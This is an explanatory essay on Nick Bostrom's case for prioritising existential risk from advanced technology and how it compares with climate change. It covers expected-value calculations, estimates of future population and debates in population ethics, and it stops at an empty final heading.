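# Existential risk from advanced technology as a priority: Bostrom's case and the comparison with climate change

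## Bostrom's argument and where climate change stands in it

An existential risk is a risk of humanity's premature extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued since the early 2000s that either outcome would be so great a loss that even a small reduction in its probability outweighs most ordinary goods. He also argues that most of the danger comes from new technology. Existential risk is usually compared with climate change, which is already under way. Much of the harm from climate change is close to certain, but most estimates suggest humanity would survive it. People deciding where to donate or what career to pursue therefore have to weigh a current harm against the chance of a far larger one.

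Bostrom was a professor at Oxford from 2008 to 2024 and directed the university's Future of Humanity Institute from its founding in 2005 until it closed, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He developed the argument in four texts. *Existential Risks* (2002) named the category and listed disasters that might belong to it. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that because the future could hold vast numbers of people, utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being that results, should care more about the safety of technological progress than about its speed. *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (2006), a two-page article for the World Economic Forum, summarized the case. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he revised the definitions and calculated the value of reducing the risk.

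### Endurable and terminal harms

In 2002 Bostrom described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people are in danger), its intensity (how badly each of them would fare) and its probability. Leaving probability aside, scope and intensity make a grid of six boxes, with these examples:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
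| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least cope with it. A terminal harm kills its victims or cripples them permanently, as a lifetime prison sentence does to one person. Bostrom's paper gives "moderate global warming" as an example of an endurable global risk, along with lost biodiversity, worldwide recessions and a dark age that eventually passes.

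Whether a disaster is existential or endurable depends on whether humanity as a whole could recover, so the death toll alone does not determine its category. For this reason, Bostrom does not count a nuclear war between India and Pakistan as existential, though it might be terminal for the cities under attack. Bostrom is explicit that endurable does not mean acceptable. A conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be an endurable global harm, but he calls such events "extremely horrible", and they would be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups. Likewise, a rise in sea level caused by warming could destroy an island nation even if humanity survives.

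Runaway warming would be worse than "moderate" warming, and the 2002 paper does list it among its existential risks. It comes last of eleven "bangs", Bostrom's name for sudden disasters that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, which the paper lists roughly from most to least probable. The first is the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines copy themselves and consume the biosphere. Nuclear war is second, a badly programmed superintelligence (an artificial mind far more capable than any human) is fourth, and an asteroid or comet impact is tenth.

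This ranking is weak evidence about the climate. Bostrom offered it as a starting point for discussion and said it was not a firm assertion. The entry on runaway warming is three sentences long and cites no climate research. In it, Bostrom writes that greenhouse gases might set off a strongly self-reinforcing process, that something similar may have happened on Venus, and that with luck people will have the technology to counteract it in time. The list also covers only extinction. Ecological destruction appears elsewhere in the paper as one way that civilisation might collapse and never recover, a type of outcome that Bostrom then thought much less probable than a bang. By 2006 Bostrom was contrasting runaway warming with "much more plausible mid-range scenarios", and adding that research and precautions against the extreme case would also help with the milder ones.

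### The 2013 definition

The later paper keeps the idea and changes the wording. An existential risk now threatens either the "premature extinction" of the intelligent life that began on Earth, or a drastic and lasting loss of the good future that such life could have had. By "humanity" Bostrom means the whole of Earth-originating intelligent life, so descendants who had changed too much to count as *Homo sapiens* would still belong to it. The paper divides existential risks into four classes by their relation to "technological maturity", a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest level that is feasible at all:

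- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for example because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events destroy those prospects for good.

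Bostrom regards all four classes as comparably serious. Someone who sees no special value in technological maturity will disagree, because they would think that a civilisation that levelled off comfortably a little above the present one had lost little. Bostrom answers that a mature civilisation could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, so the case for treating the second class as comparably serious depends on how much those extra lives count.

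A climate catastrophe short of extinction would also have to fall into the second class. If warming brought down civilisation everywhere but left survivors, the definition would count this as an existential catastrophe only if no later generation ever rebuilt. Bostrom thinks it reasonable to expect rebuilding even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why recovery would fail. One possible explanation, from his 2002 paper, is that modern societies may already have used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals that a primitive society would need to rebuild.

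The 2013 scheme also accounts for duration. Its new grid extends scope beyond "global" to harms that affect humanity for numerous generations, and then to harms that affect all or almost all future generations. Risks count as existential only if they fall in this last category and the harm is "crushing", meaning that it kills people or permanently and drastically lowers their quality of life. Warming that lasts for many centuries clearly affects more than the present generation, but that alone does not make it an existential risk.

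### Why new technology carries most of the risk

Bostrom focuses on technology partly because natural hazards are unlikely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. Humanity has already survived asteroids, supervolcanoes, earthquakes and natural epidemics for hundreds of thousands of years. If natural hazards carried a 1% chance of extinction each century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion, so the true risk is presumably far lower than 1%. Studies of particular hazards support this conclusion. Bostrom noted in 2006 that an asteroid would have to be considerably more than a kilometre across to threaten extinction, and that objects of that size strike the Earth less than once in 500,000 years on average.

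People have not lived with engineered pathogens, self-replicating machines or superintelligence, so humanity's past survival gives no reason to be confident that it would survive them.

Bostrom pointed out a weakness in the inference from humanity's long survival to a low natural risk of extinction in his 2002 paper. Nobody can observe their own species' extinction. Even if natural disasters sterilised most planets like Earth, all observers would be on the planets that escaped and would see a long history of survival. How far this undermines the inference depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from the fact of one's own existence. Bostrom therefore based his claim about technology on "direct considerations", going through the candidate disasters one at a time and finding that the worst of them come from human activity.

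The case for worry has to rest on particular mechanisms, because the lack of a long record of surviving a technology is not evidence that it is dangerous. Many inventions are new and harmless. The missing record only removes a reason for calm. It also doesn't distinguish AI from climate change. Industrial greenhouse emissions are only a couple of centuries old, and past survival gives little comfort about a warming as fast and as large as they might cause. If Bostrom is right to rank warming below engineered pathogens or superintelligence, the reason must be what each of them could do and how likely it is to do it.

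For most of these dangers, nobody can calculate a probability from past frequencies. Bostrom uses probability to mean the confidence that a reasonable person should have on the available evidence. The 2013 paper gives the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe for someone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. Bostrom had earlier applied the same reasoning to the first atomic bomb test. Some people worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom holds that the test carried an existential risk given what people knew then.

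Bostrom does not oppose technology. His definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent stagnation, so humanity would have no chance of avoiding one if it stopped developing technology.

### What Bostrom has told interviewers

In July 2016, the Financial Times reported in *Artificial intelligence* (2016) that a runaway superintelligence topped the Future of Humanity Institute's list of existential threats, so climate change came lower, if it was on the list at all. Three years later, Bostrom said in Business Insider's *AI is a greater threat to human existence than climate change* (2019) that "AI is a bigger threat to human existence than climate change", and that climate change would not be the biggest change of the century. The headline left out his qualification that AI "could turn out really well for humanity", whereas climate change is unlikely to lead to anything good. He said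 AI could also turn out really badly, in which case the result would be far worse than climate change.

These claims are about the worst that advanced technology and climate change could do, and how much each will alter the world. They do not imply that climate change will do little harm or that governments spend too much on it. The possible benefits of a technology also matter for policy, because blocking it could mean losing great benefits, a loss that cutting emissions of a harmful gas does not involve in the same way.

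Worry about AI has since spread well beyond Oxford. Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, described fears of AI wiping out humanity as surging that September. Bostrom's own tone has shifted somewhat. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, reports that when the *London Standard* asked whether his 2019 comparison still held, Bostrom neither repeated nor withdrew it. He replied that civilisation might always destroy itself in some other way before it could gamble on superintelligence. His working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting. But it counts only the interests of people who already exist, so it does not refute his 2013 argument.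 According to the paper, existential risk becomes a central concern once possible future generations also count, and Bostrom left that analysis for later work.

### The comparison in terms of expected value

The argument relies on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Take a bicycle worth £600 that its owner leaves at a railway station every day, with a 5% chance of theft over the year. The expected loss is 5% of £600, or £30. A better lock that cuts the chance to 2% reduces the expected loss to £12, so it is worth buying for anything less than £18. Each owner loses either £600 or nothing, but among a hundred such owners the better locks would prevent about three thefts, an average saving of £18 each. Humanity has only one future, which is one reason some philosophers hesitate to apply the method to it.

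Carried over, it gives a simple inequality. Let Δp be the amount by which some effort lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe, V the value that the catastrophe would destroy, and B the sure benefit that the same effort would bring if it went elsewhere. Lowering the risk does more expected good when

Δp × V > B.

Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in eight million has the same expected value as saving a thousand lives, if only the roughly eight billion people now alive are counted. If the count is instead the 10^16 future lives that extinction would prevent, a figure Bostrom calls conservative, a reduction of one part in ten trillion is enough. Because such small reductions can matter this much, Bostrom proposes the rule of thumb "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

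The first term, Δp, is the change that the effort makes to the risk. If nobody knows how to reduce a risk, Δp can be close to zero even when the risk is large. Bostrom allowed for this in 2002, writing that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if people's actions can significantly raise or lower its probability. A survey showing that experts fear some technology would therefore not be enough to establish whether the inequality holds. Someone would also need to estimate how much a further million pounds, or a further hundred researchers, would change the risk.

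Climate change enters the comparison mainly through B. Cutting emissions prevents deaths, illness and lost income that are otherwise largely certain to occur. Because the harm reaches every country, B may be very large, however well humanity as a whole endures it. Cutting emissions also makes extreme warming less likely, so if extreme warming could cause an existential catastrophe, cutting emissions lowers existential risk too. The full comparison is therefore between V times the drop in technological risk and the ordinary benefits of limiting warming plus V times any drop in existential risk that comes with them.

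## How large the loss would be

Most of the value that an existential catastrophe would destroy lies in the lives of people who do not exist yet. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between that war and extinction was "very much greater".

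Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing the rest would add only 80 million deaths. But those 80 million survivors could have descendants, and extinction would prevent those descendants from ever living. Parfit pointed out that the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If a billion-year history lasted a single day, ten thousand years of civilisation would take up less than a second. This argument assumes that the survivors would recover. If they never rebuilt, the 99% war would also destroy much of the future, and the gap between the two wars would shrink.

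Parfit thought that two very different groups would agree with him. For classical utilitarians, the loss would be all the happiness that future people would have had. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares most about the highest achievements in science, art and progress towards a just world, which they expect to come in future centuries. They can think extinction terrible without thinking a future with a thousand times as many people would be a thousand times better. Bostrom's calculations rely on something closer to the utilitarian reason, because they multiply the value of a life by the number of lives.

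### From 10^16 lives to 10^52

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom quotes Parfit and then calculates how much human life could be lost. He assumes that a life usually has positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived or whether the person exists yet, which many philosophers dispute. He then supposes that Earth could sustain a population of a billion for Parfit's billion years. That makes 10^9 × 10^9 = 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each.

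Suppose some effort lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, say from 10% to 9.999999%. One percentage point is 10^-2, and a millionth of that is 10^-8, so the expected gain is

10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8 lives,

or a hundred million. The sum takes for granted that no later disaster would cut the billion years short.

The Earth estimate is based on a population of a billion, about an eighth of today's, and leaves out both space settlement and minds that run on computers. Bostrom's larger estimates include these. For space settlement by biological humans alone, he estimates 10^34 life-years. He starts from the part of the universe that people could ever reach, estimates the number of stars in it, and supposes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. Each planet would support 10^18 life-years, the same as in the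 Earth estimate, so the total is equivalent to about 10^16 Earths.

The largest estimate counts simulated people instead of biological ones. Bostrom uses the futurist Robert Bradbury's estimate that efficient computers powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second. If a human brain performs 10^17 operations a second, one star could run 10^25 minds at once. Stars last about five billion years on average, so all the reachable stars together could support 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length. The estimate holds only if simulated brains are conscious. Bostrom describes a future run by machines without consciousness as "in a relevant sense uninhabited".

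He does not ask readers to trust the largest figure. Give it only a 1% chance of being correct, he suggests, and then consider lowering existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. That cut is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^-20, so the expected gain should be

10^-20 × 10^-2 × 10^52 = 10^30 lives.

Bostrom gives the result as "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^11 × 10^9, or 10^20 lives. The correct figure is 10^30, ten billion times larger. The error understates his case but doesn't change the conclusion, because anyone who accepts his method would reach the same conclusion with either number.

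Bostrom concludes from these sums that one might rank even the tiniest reduction in existential risk above any ordinary good, including the certain saving of a billion lives. He adds that saving a billion lives would also raise or lower existential risk a little, and that this side effect would almost certainly matter more than the direct benefit. By that reasoning, a climate policy's effect on existential risk would matter more than its other effects, even if it were slight and nobody knew whether it would raise or lower the risk. Bostrom concedes in a note that extremely small chances and infinite values raise unresolved problems.

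### Why safety matters more than speed

Numbers this large can seem like a reason to settle space quickly. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom began by estimating what humanity loses by delaying settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each, about 10^23 potential lives would be lost with every century of delay, or more than ten trillion a second. If simulated minds are counted, the loss rises to about 10^29 lives a second. Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for this loss from delay, though later writers often use it for the loss that extinction would cause.

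A utilitarian might conclude that nothing matters more than faster technological progress. Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more, because any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent is tiny beside the length of the future. Suppose that the future would last T years and produce the same value in each. A delay of D years loses a fraction D/T of the total, while one extra percentage point of probability that the future happens at all gains a hundredth of it. The two balance when

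D = T/100.

Galaxies last for billions of years. Even if they could support life for only one billion years, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space colonization by ten million years, in line with Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years". The number of lives per year cancels out, so the result is the same whether each star supports ten billion people or 10^25 simulated minds. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by more than one millionth of one percentage point.

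Bostrom wrote that standard utilitarians should therefore make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Someone who counted only existing people would care more about developing technology quickly, since those people might die before its benefits arrived.

The same formula makes a temporary setback from warming look small. If warming cost civilisation a century of progress but left its later prospects intact, the loss would be a hundred parts in a billion, equal to a rise in existential risk of one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. The calculation omits any suffering during that century, and preventing that suffering is the ordinary benefit of climate policy.

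### Maxipok and maximin

In 2003 Bostrom summed up his advice to utilitarians as "Minimize existential risk!" In 2013 he presented a more cautious version, maxipok, named for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome". He called it "at best" a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, and he acknowledged that morality has other aims. The rule is meant for setting priorities. Bostrom argued that altruism is scarce, so people should not use it on projects that achieve far less than others would.

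People can confuse maxipok with maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Suppose one policy carries a 2% risk of extinction and another carries a 3% risk but makes life more enjoyable in the meantime. The worst case under both is extinction, so a follower of maximin would compare only how pleasant life is beforehand and choose the riskier policy, while a follower of maxipok would choose the safer one. Bostrom notes that nobody can eliminate existential risk. For example, a change in the physical state of empty space might already be spreading towards the Earth from a distant galaxy, destroying everything in its way. Since extinction is therefore always the worst case, under maximin everyone should be "partying as if there were no tomorrow", which he considers implausible.

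### How many people are likely to live

Bostrom counts the people whom a planet or a star could support. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this is a poor guide to how many people will live. He collects several estimates that multiply the number of people a region could hold by how long humanity might live there. Some come from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers who defend longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

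| Region and source | Lives per century | Duration | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^10 | 1 million years | 10^14 |
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10^9 | 1 billion years | 10^16 |
| Earth (MacAskill) | 10^10 | 500 million years | 5 × 10^16 |
| Solar System (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^19 | 10 billion years | 10^27 |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^25 | 10 trillion years | 10^36 |

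Greaves and MacAskill's figure for the Earth is one hundredth of the one Bostrom calls his most conservative, mainly because they assume humanity will last only a million years. But all five figures depend on the assumption that population stays near the level that resources allow.

For most of history, people generally had more children whenever they could feed them. Since industrialisation, women's education and work, social norms and declining religious belief have affected family size more than food supply has. Thorstad cites 2022 figures that put the world average at about 2.3 children per woman, down from over five in 1965. The average was 1.1 in South Korea, 1.3 in Italy and 1.8 in the United States. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself, and demographers see no reason for the decline to stop at that level.

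Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, whose projection Thorstad uses, find that if the average settles at 1.66 children per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion people would be born from now on. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. At that rate, each generation is about four-fifths the size of the one before. The series 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … adds up to 5, so all future generations together are about five times as large as the next one. At around 130 million births a year, a thirty-year generation has about four billion people, which gives a total of about 20 billion. Even at an average of 1.8 children, Geruso and Spears project only about 30 billion future births.

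If they are right, lowering the risk of extinction by 10^-8 would save about 300 lives in expectation, instead of Bostrom's hundred million. The losses from climate change and extinction would also be much closer in scale. Thorstad cites work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden which suggests that wars and famines in the coming decades might reduce the number of future lives by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. A climate disaster that caused famines on that scale would no longer be negligible compared with extinction.

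Fertility might recover, for example if religious groups with large families become a growing share of the population or if technology makes raising children easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling fast even in the groups where it is highest, that children only partly inherit their parents' preferences about family size, and that such groups would need many centuries to become a large share of the world. Birth rates also fell while washing machines, disposable nappies and much shorter working hours arrived. These replies make a recovery less likely without ruling it out. The projection also requires fertility to stay below replacement for many centuries, and nobody has tested a demographic model over such a period.

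A small chance of a very large future population could be enough to restore most of Bostrom's argument. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) points out that if there is a 1% chance that humanity will try to create as many people as possible, the expected population is only a hundred times smaller than if this were certain. Bostrom's 10^16 lives would become 10^14, and lowering the risk by 10^-8 would still save a million lives in expectation.

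Nobody has derived the 1%, though. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay objected that expected payoffs in ordinary life often shrink as the promised rewards grow, and saw no reason to exempt astronomical rewards. With Bostrom's low estimate, a large future population adds more to the expected total than 30 billion certain births if its probability exceeds about three in a million. That threshold is low, but this argument makes the case for reducing risk depend on an outcome that demographers think unlikely, and some philosophers distrust expected value when it depends on improbable outcomes.

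Moving into space would not remove the problem. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, humanity spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Thorstad argues that colonists would have little reason to leave a new planet until it became crowded. If that takes a thousand years and the next star is five light-years away, people spread about twenty times more slowly than in Tarsney's model. If stars are evenly spread, the number reached grows with the cube of distance, so by any given date people would have reached only about one eight-thousandth as many.

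Tarsney asked when a million dollars does more good spent on preventing extinction than on buying 10,000 years of healthy life. In his model, preventing extinction does more good if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.34% a century. With Thorstad's slower rate of space settlement, the risk has to be below about 0.145% a century.

Thorstad notes that people could program digital populations to value expansion, in which case these populations might come much closer than humans to filling the available space. In the largest estimates, both the number of minds that could exist and the chance of ever approaching that number therefore depend on digital minds.

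### Futures between good and ruined

Even someone who accepts Bostrom's numbers can doubt that maxipok is the right way to use them. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) agree that the long-term future matters enormously, but they object to sorting all futures into those that are OK and those that are catastrophes.

In their example, small terrorist groups could one day kill everyone with advanced biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from these weapons this century from 1% to zero. It would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. A 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe, so anyone following maxipok would accept the government. But if the undamaged future is worth 100, refusing has an expected value of 99 and accepting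 has an expected value of 95.

The same reasoning can be put in general terms. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, counting a catastrophe as zero. With P₀ and K₀ for doing nothing and P₁ and K₁ for taking some action, the action's expected gain is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The left-hand product is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The right-hand product is the gain or loss from changing how good the future is if humanity avoids catastrophe. For the world government, the two products are 0.01 × 100 = 1 and 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, a net loss of 4. Maxipok includes only the left-hand product, so it is reliable only when the right-hand product is small by comparison.

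The loss would be small if almost all futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nobody could steer the world to a point in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. They quote Bostrom as writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. They then consider three reasons to expect a sharp division.

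Bostrom has suggested that any civilisation above some moral threshold might gradually approach the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi object that an immortal dictator could learn what is valuable and not care, or could deliberately avoid learning it. Another version of the idea is that very rich people run out of selfish uses for their wealth and spend the rest on moral goals. But those goals might be mistaken, for example if they fill the galaxy with temples to their god.

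Value might also have a ceiling. A society of a hundred billion free and happy people seems nearly as good as any society could be, so perhaps most civilisations that survive will come close to the maximum. For this to support maxipok, the ceiling must be low enough for most futures to reach and high enough that the present world falls well short of it. MacAskill and Assadi also find it implausible that suffering has a matching floor. Humanity could reach about 10^22 star systems. Suppose the value of happiness nearly reached its ceiling with one system, while the badness of suffering grew with every system added. Then a chance of more than one in 10^22 that suffering would fill them all would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and the argument would favour extinction, the opposite of maxipok.

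The best use of matter and energy might be over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. Every future that missed it would then be nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which is weak evidence that peak experiences can be extremely intense. On the other hand, perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus.

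Even if the best use is that much better, different groups may divide the resources. If people who use them in the best way control a tenth of the universe, the future achieves roughly a tenth of its potential, and the same holds for any other share. Giving such people a slightly larger share would then improve the future, even if it prevented no catastrophe.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that events other than existential catastrophes could have permanent effects. A defender of maxipok could object that dictatorships and wars eventually fade. They reply that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work) could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could store exact copies of itself and compare later versions with the originals. Distances between stars might also make settled systems easy to defend, so whoever arrived first could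 keep them. MacAskill and Assadi think permanent arrangements like these are at least as likely as extinction this century. They would widen the priority from existential risk to any event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand.

The world government example depends heavily on its numbers. If the government removed a 10% risk of extinction at the same 5% cost, expected value would rise from 90 to 95 and maxipok would give the right answer. One failure also doesn't refute a rule of thumb, which people judge by how often it guides them well and whether a better one is available. MacAskill and Assadi attack a stricter version of maxipok than Bostrom's. Their version says that in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is near the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. Some of the outcomes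 they fear, such as a permanent totalitarian regime, can already count as existential catastrophes under Bostrom's definition. Their objection is strongest for moderate losses that last forever, but the permanence of such losses is harder to predict than that of extinction, because a 5% loss is permanent only if every later attempt to repair it fails.

If such losses count, warming could damage the long-term future without threatening to end it. Permanently losing one part in a thousand of the future's value would be about as bad, in expectation, as adding a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction. This argument requires identifying a harm from warming that later generations could never undo. The extinction of other species is an obvious candidate, though it is hard to say how much it would lower the value of the future.

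## Whether people not yet born count

Bostrom's estimates of the loss depend on counting people who do not exist yet. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, so extra happy lives add value. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, often those who already exist.

The two views differ on how bad a painless extinction would be. Suppose an otherwise harmless virus left everyone on Earth infertile. Everyone alive would live out a comfortable life, and humanity would end in about a century. On the total view, this would be almost as bad as killing everyone tomorrow, because nearly all of the loss lies in lives that would never begin. Someone who counts only the well-being of existing people would regret little beyond the disappointment of those who wanted children and the hardships of an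 ageing world.

Violent extinction is bad on both views, but on the person-affecting view it is bad only in proportion to the number of people killed. This reverses Parfit's comparison, because a war that kills 99% of people does 99% of the harm of one that kills everyone. Temporary disasters also matter more relative to extinction. If a climate disaster killed 820 million people, a tenth of the world's 8.2 billion, and humanity then recovered, it would be a tenth as bad as extinction. If Bostrom's 10^16 future lives also count, it would be less than a ten-millionth as bad.

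### The case for counting extra lives

Most people accept that pain matters whenever it occurs. If a hiker leaves broken glass in a wood and a child born decades later steps on it, the cut hurts as much as it would have hurt a child who was alive when the hiker passed. Defenders of the total view extend this idea to whole lives. The prospect that a child would live in constant agony is a reason not to conceive it, so the prospect that a child would live happily seems to be a reason to conceive it.

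Parfit also identified the hardest problem for the total view, which he named the repugnant conclusion. Suppose one world has ten billion people whose lives are each worth 100 units of well-being, a total of one trillion. Another has two trillion people whose lives are each worth one unit, so barely worth living. The second world's total is two trillion, so on the total view it is the better world, which most people find very hard to believe.

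Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion and attribute the discomfort to people's inability to picture such large numbers. Others change the theory, but the alternatives also have problems. If only average well-being matters, adding people in slightly milder agony to a world where everyone is in agony is an improvement. Another option is to subtract a threshold, say 10 units, from each person's well-being before adding up the total. The small population then scores 900 billion and the huge one scores minus 18 trillion, which avoids the repugnant conclusion. But under this rule, adding people whose lives are worth 5 units makes the world worse, even though those people are glad to be alive.

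The repugnant conclusion is a weaker objection to the argument about extinction than it may seem, because it concerns trading quality of life for numbers of people, and preventing extinction doesn't require that trade. Bostrom thinks future lives could be considerably better than the average life today, with less disease, poverty and injustice. If each were worth 100 units, subtracting a threshold of 10 from each would reduce the estimated loss by only a tenth.

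### The case for counting only particular people

According to the person-affecting view, a person who never exists misses nothing, so their absence is bad for no one. This explains why nobody mourns the inhabitants that Mars does not have. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the view in a much-repeated slogan, that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. The view also fits the ordinary judgement that a couple who decide against having children have not wronged the children they might have had.

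But suppose a couple know that any child they conceive now will suffer constantly and die at the age of three. If a happy child gains nothing by coming into existence, because there was nobody to be worse off beforehand, the same reasoning seems to imply that a miserable child loses nothing and that conceiving it does no harm, a conclusion hardly anyone accepts.

The usual repair is to count misery in new lives as bad without counting happiness in new lives as good. This works for the couple but has a strange implication for human extinction. Suppose that ten billion people will live in some future century and that one in a thousand will have a life not worth living. Only those ten million lives would count, so preventing the whole century would be an improvement, and someone who meant to be neutral about extinction would end up in favour of it. A defender can let happy lives offset miserable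 ones without adding any value beyond that. They then have to explain why happiness can offset agony yet has no value on its own.

### Climate policy changes who is born

The dispute affects climate change as much as extinction. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so if a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A large policy, such as a rapid phase-out of coal, changes where people work, when they travel and whom they meet. After a century or two, hardly anyone alive would have existed without the policy.

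Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. Suppose that if emissions continue, five billion people will be alive in 2200 with lives worth 60 units of wellbeing each. If countries make deep cuts, a different five billion will be alive with lives worth 80. Continued emissions seem clearly worse, but nobody in the first group could complain that emissions had left them worse off, because they would never have existed otherwise and their lives are still worth living.

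Anyone who dismisses extinction because the people it would prevent from being born don't exist needs another reason to care about most of the damage that warming will do in later centuries. Nearer harms don't raise this problem because they can affect people who are already alive. A child who is five in 2026 will be 79 in 2100, and climate policy can make that child's life better or worse.

One way out is to say that if the same number of people will live either way, it is better that they live well, whoever they are. This principle counts against the emissions in the example but doesn't apply to extinction, where the numbers differ. Someone who accepts it could give full weight to climate damage in 2200 and none to generations that never exist, which is probably close to what many people believe.

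The philosopher John Broome has argued that this position is hard to hold consistently. Suppose that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, whether their life is worth 60 or 80. If each addition is exactly as good as adding nobody, the two additions must be equally good, but adding the life worth 80 is better. A defender can reply that the worlds with and without the added person cannot be ranked, so neither is better and they are not equally good. That restores consistency, but it leaves many choices without an answer, including choices between climate policies that change the size of the population.

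Another reply appeals to rights. A government might wrong the people of 2200 by leaving them without the means for a decent life, even if it hasn't made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Extinction leaves nobody to hold such a right, so this reply also supports action on climate more directly than it supports Bostrom's priority.

### Reasons that do not rely on adding up lives

Bostrom argues that many other moral views also give people reason to prevent existential catastrophe. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who in 1989 described the future of humanity as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects". This project includes the search for knowledge, the arts, the hope for a more just and peaceful society, and parents' hopes that their grandchildren will have families in turn. Adams thought people owe it some loyalty. People can care how human history continues,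 just as they can care about the shape of their whole life and not only about each separate experience. On this view, extinction would be bad because it would end the project, regardless of how many people would have taken part.

Adams included particular cultural traditions in the project, "in all their accidental historic and ethnic diversity". A rise in sea level that scattered the people of an island nation would therefore damage the project even if humanity survived.

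Bostrom adds that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences of people now alive. He also thinks it plausible that, after careful discussion, most of the world's population would support preventing one even if they did not consider future people, though he offers no survey to show this. People may also have duties to their ancestors, as custodians of an inheritance they should pass on. And if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, killing everyone is presumably wrong too.

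Bostrom also offers an argument for people who cannot decide between moral theories. Humanity may be confused about what is valuable, so it should preserve its ability to find out and to act on what it learns. Extinction would permanently remove that ability. Even someone who doubts the total view therefore has a reason to try to prevent extinction.

These arguments show that extinction would be bad, but not that it would be a million times worse than other disasters. Bostrom grants that moral theories may differ substantially in how much priority they give to preventing it. Loyalty to the human project might rank alongside loyalty to one's country or concern for the poor. It gives no obvious reason to prefer reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point to a large and certain benefit. Justifying that preference requires the total view or something like it.

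The philosopher James Lenman rejects even the weaker conclusion, at least in part. According to a note by Bostrom, Lenman thinks the date of human extinction hardly matters, provided it does not come too soon. Humanity will die out eventually, and some generation will have to face the end whenever it comes. The timing of a person's death matters greatly, even though death is inevitable, because a person has an interest in living longer, but it isn't clear that a species has any interests beyond those of its members. A supporter of the total view would answer that a later end means more good lives before it. Lenman's proviso limits the practical disagreement, because the catastrophes that worry Bostrom could happen within the lifetimes of people alive today.

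### What a 1% risk means for the living

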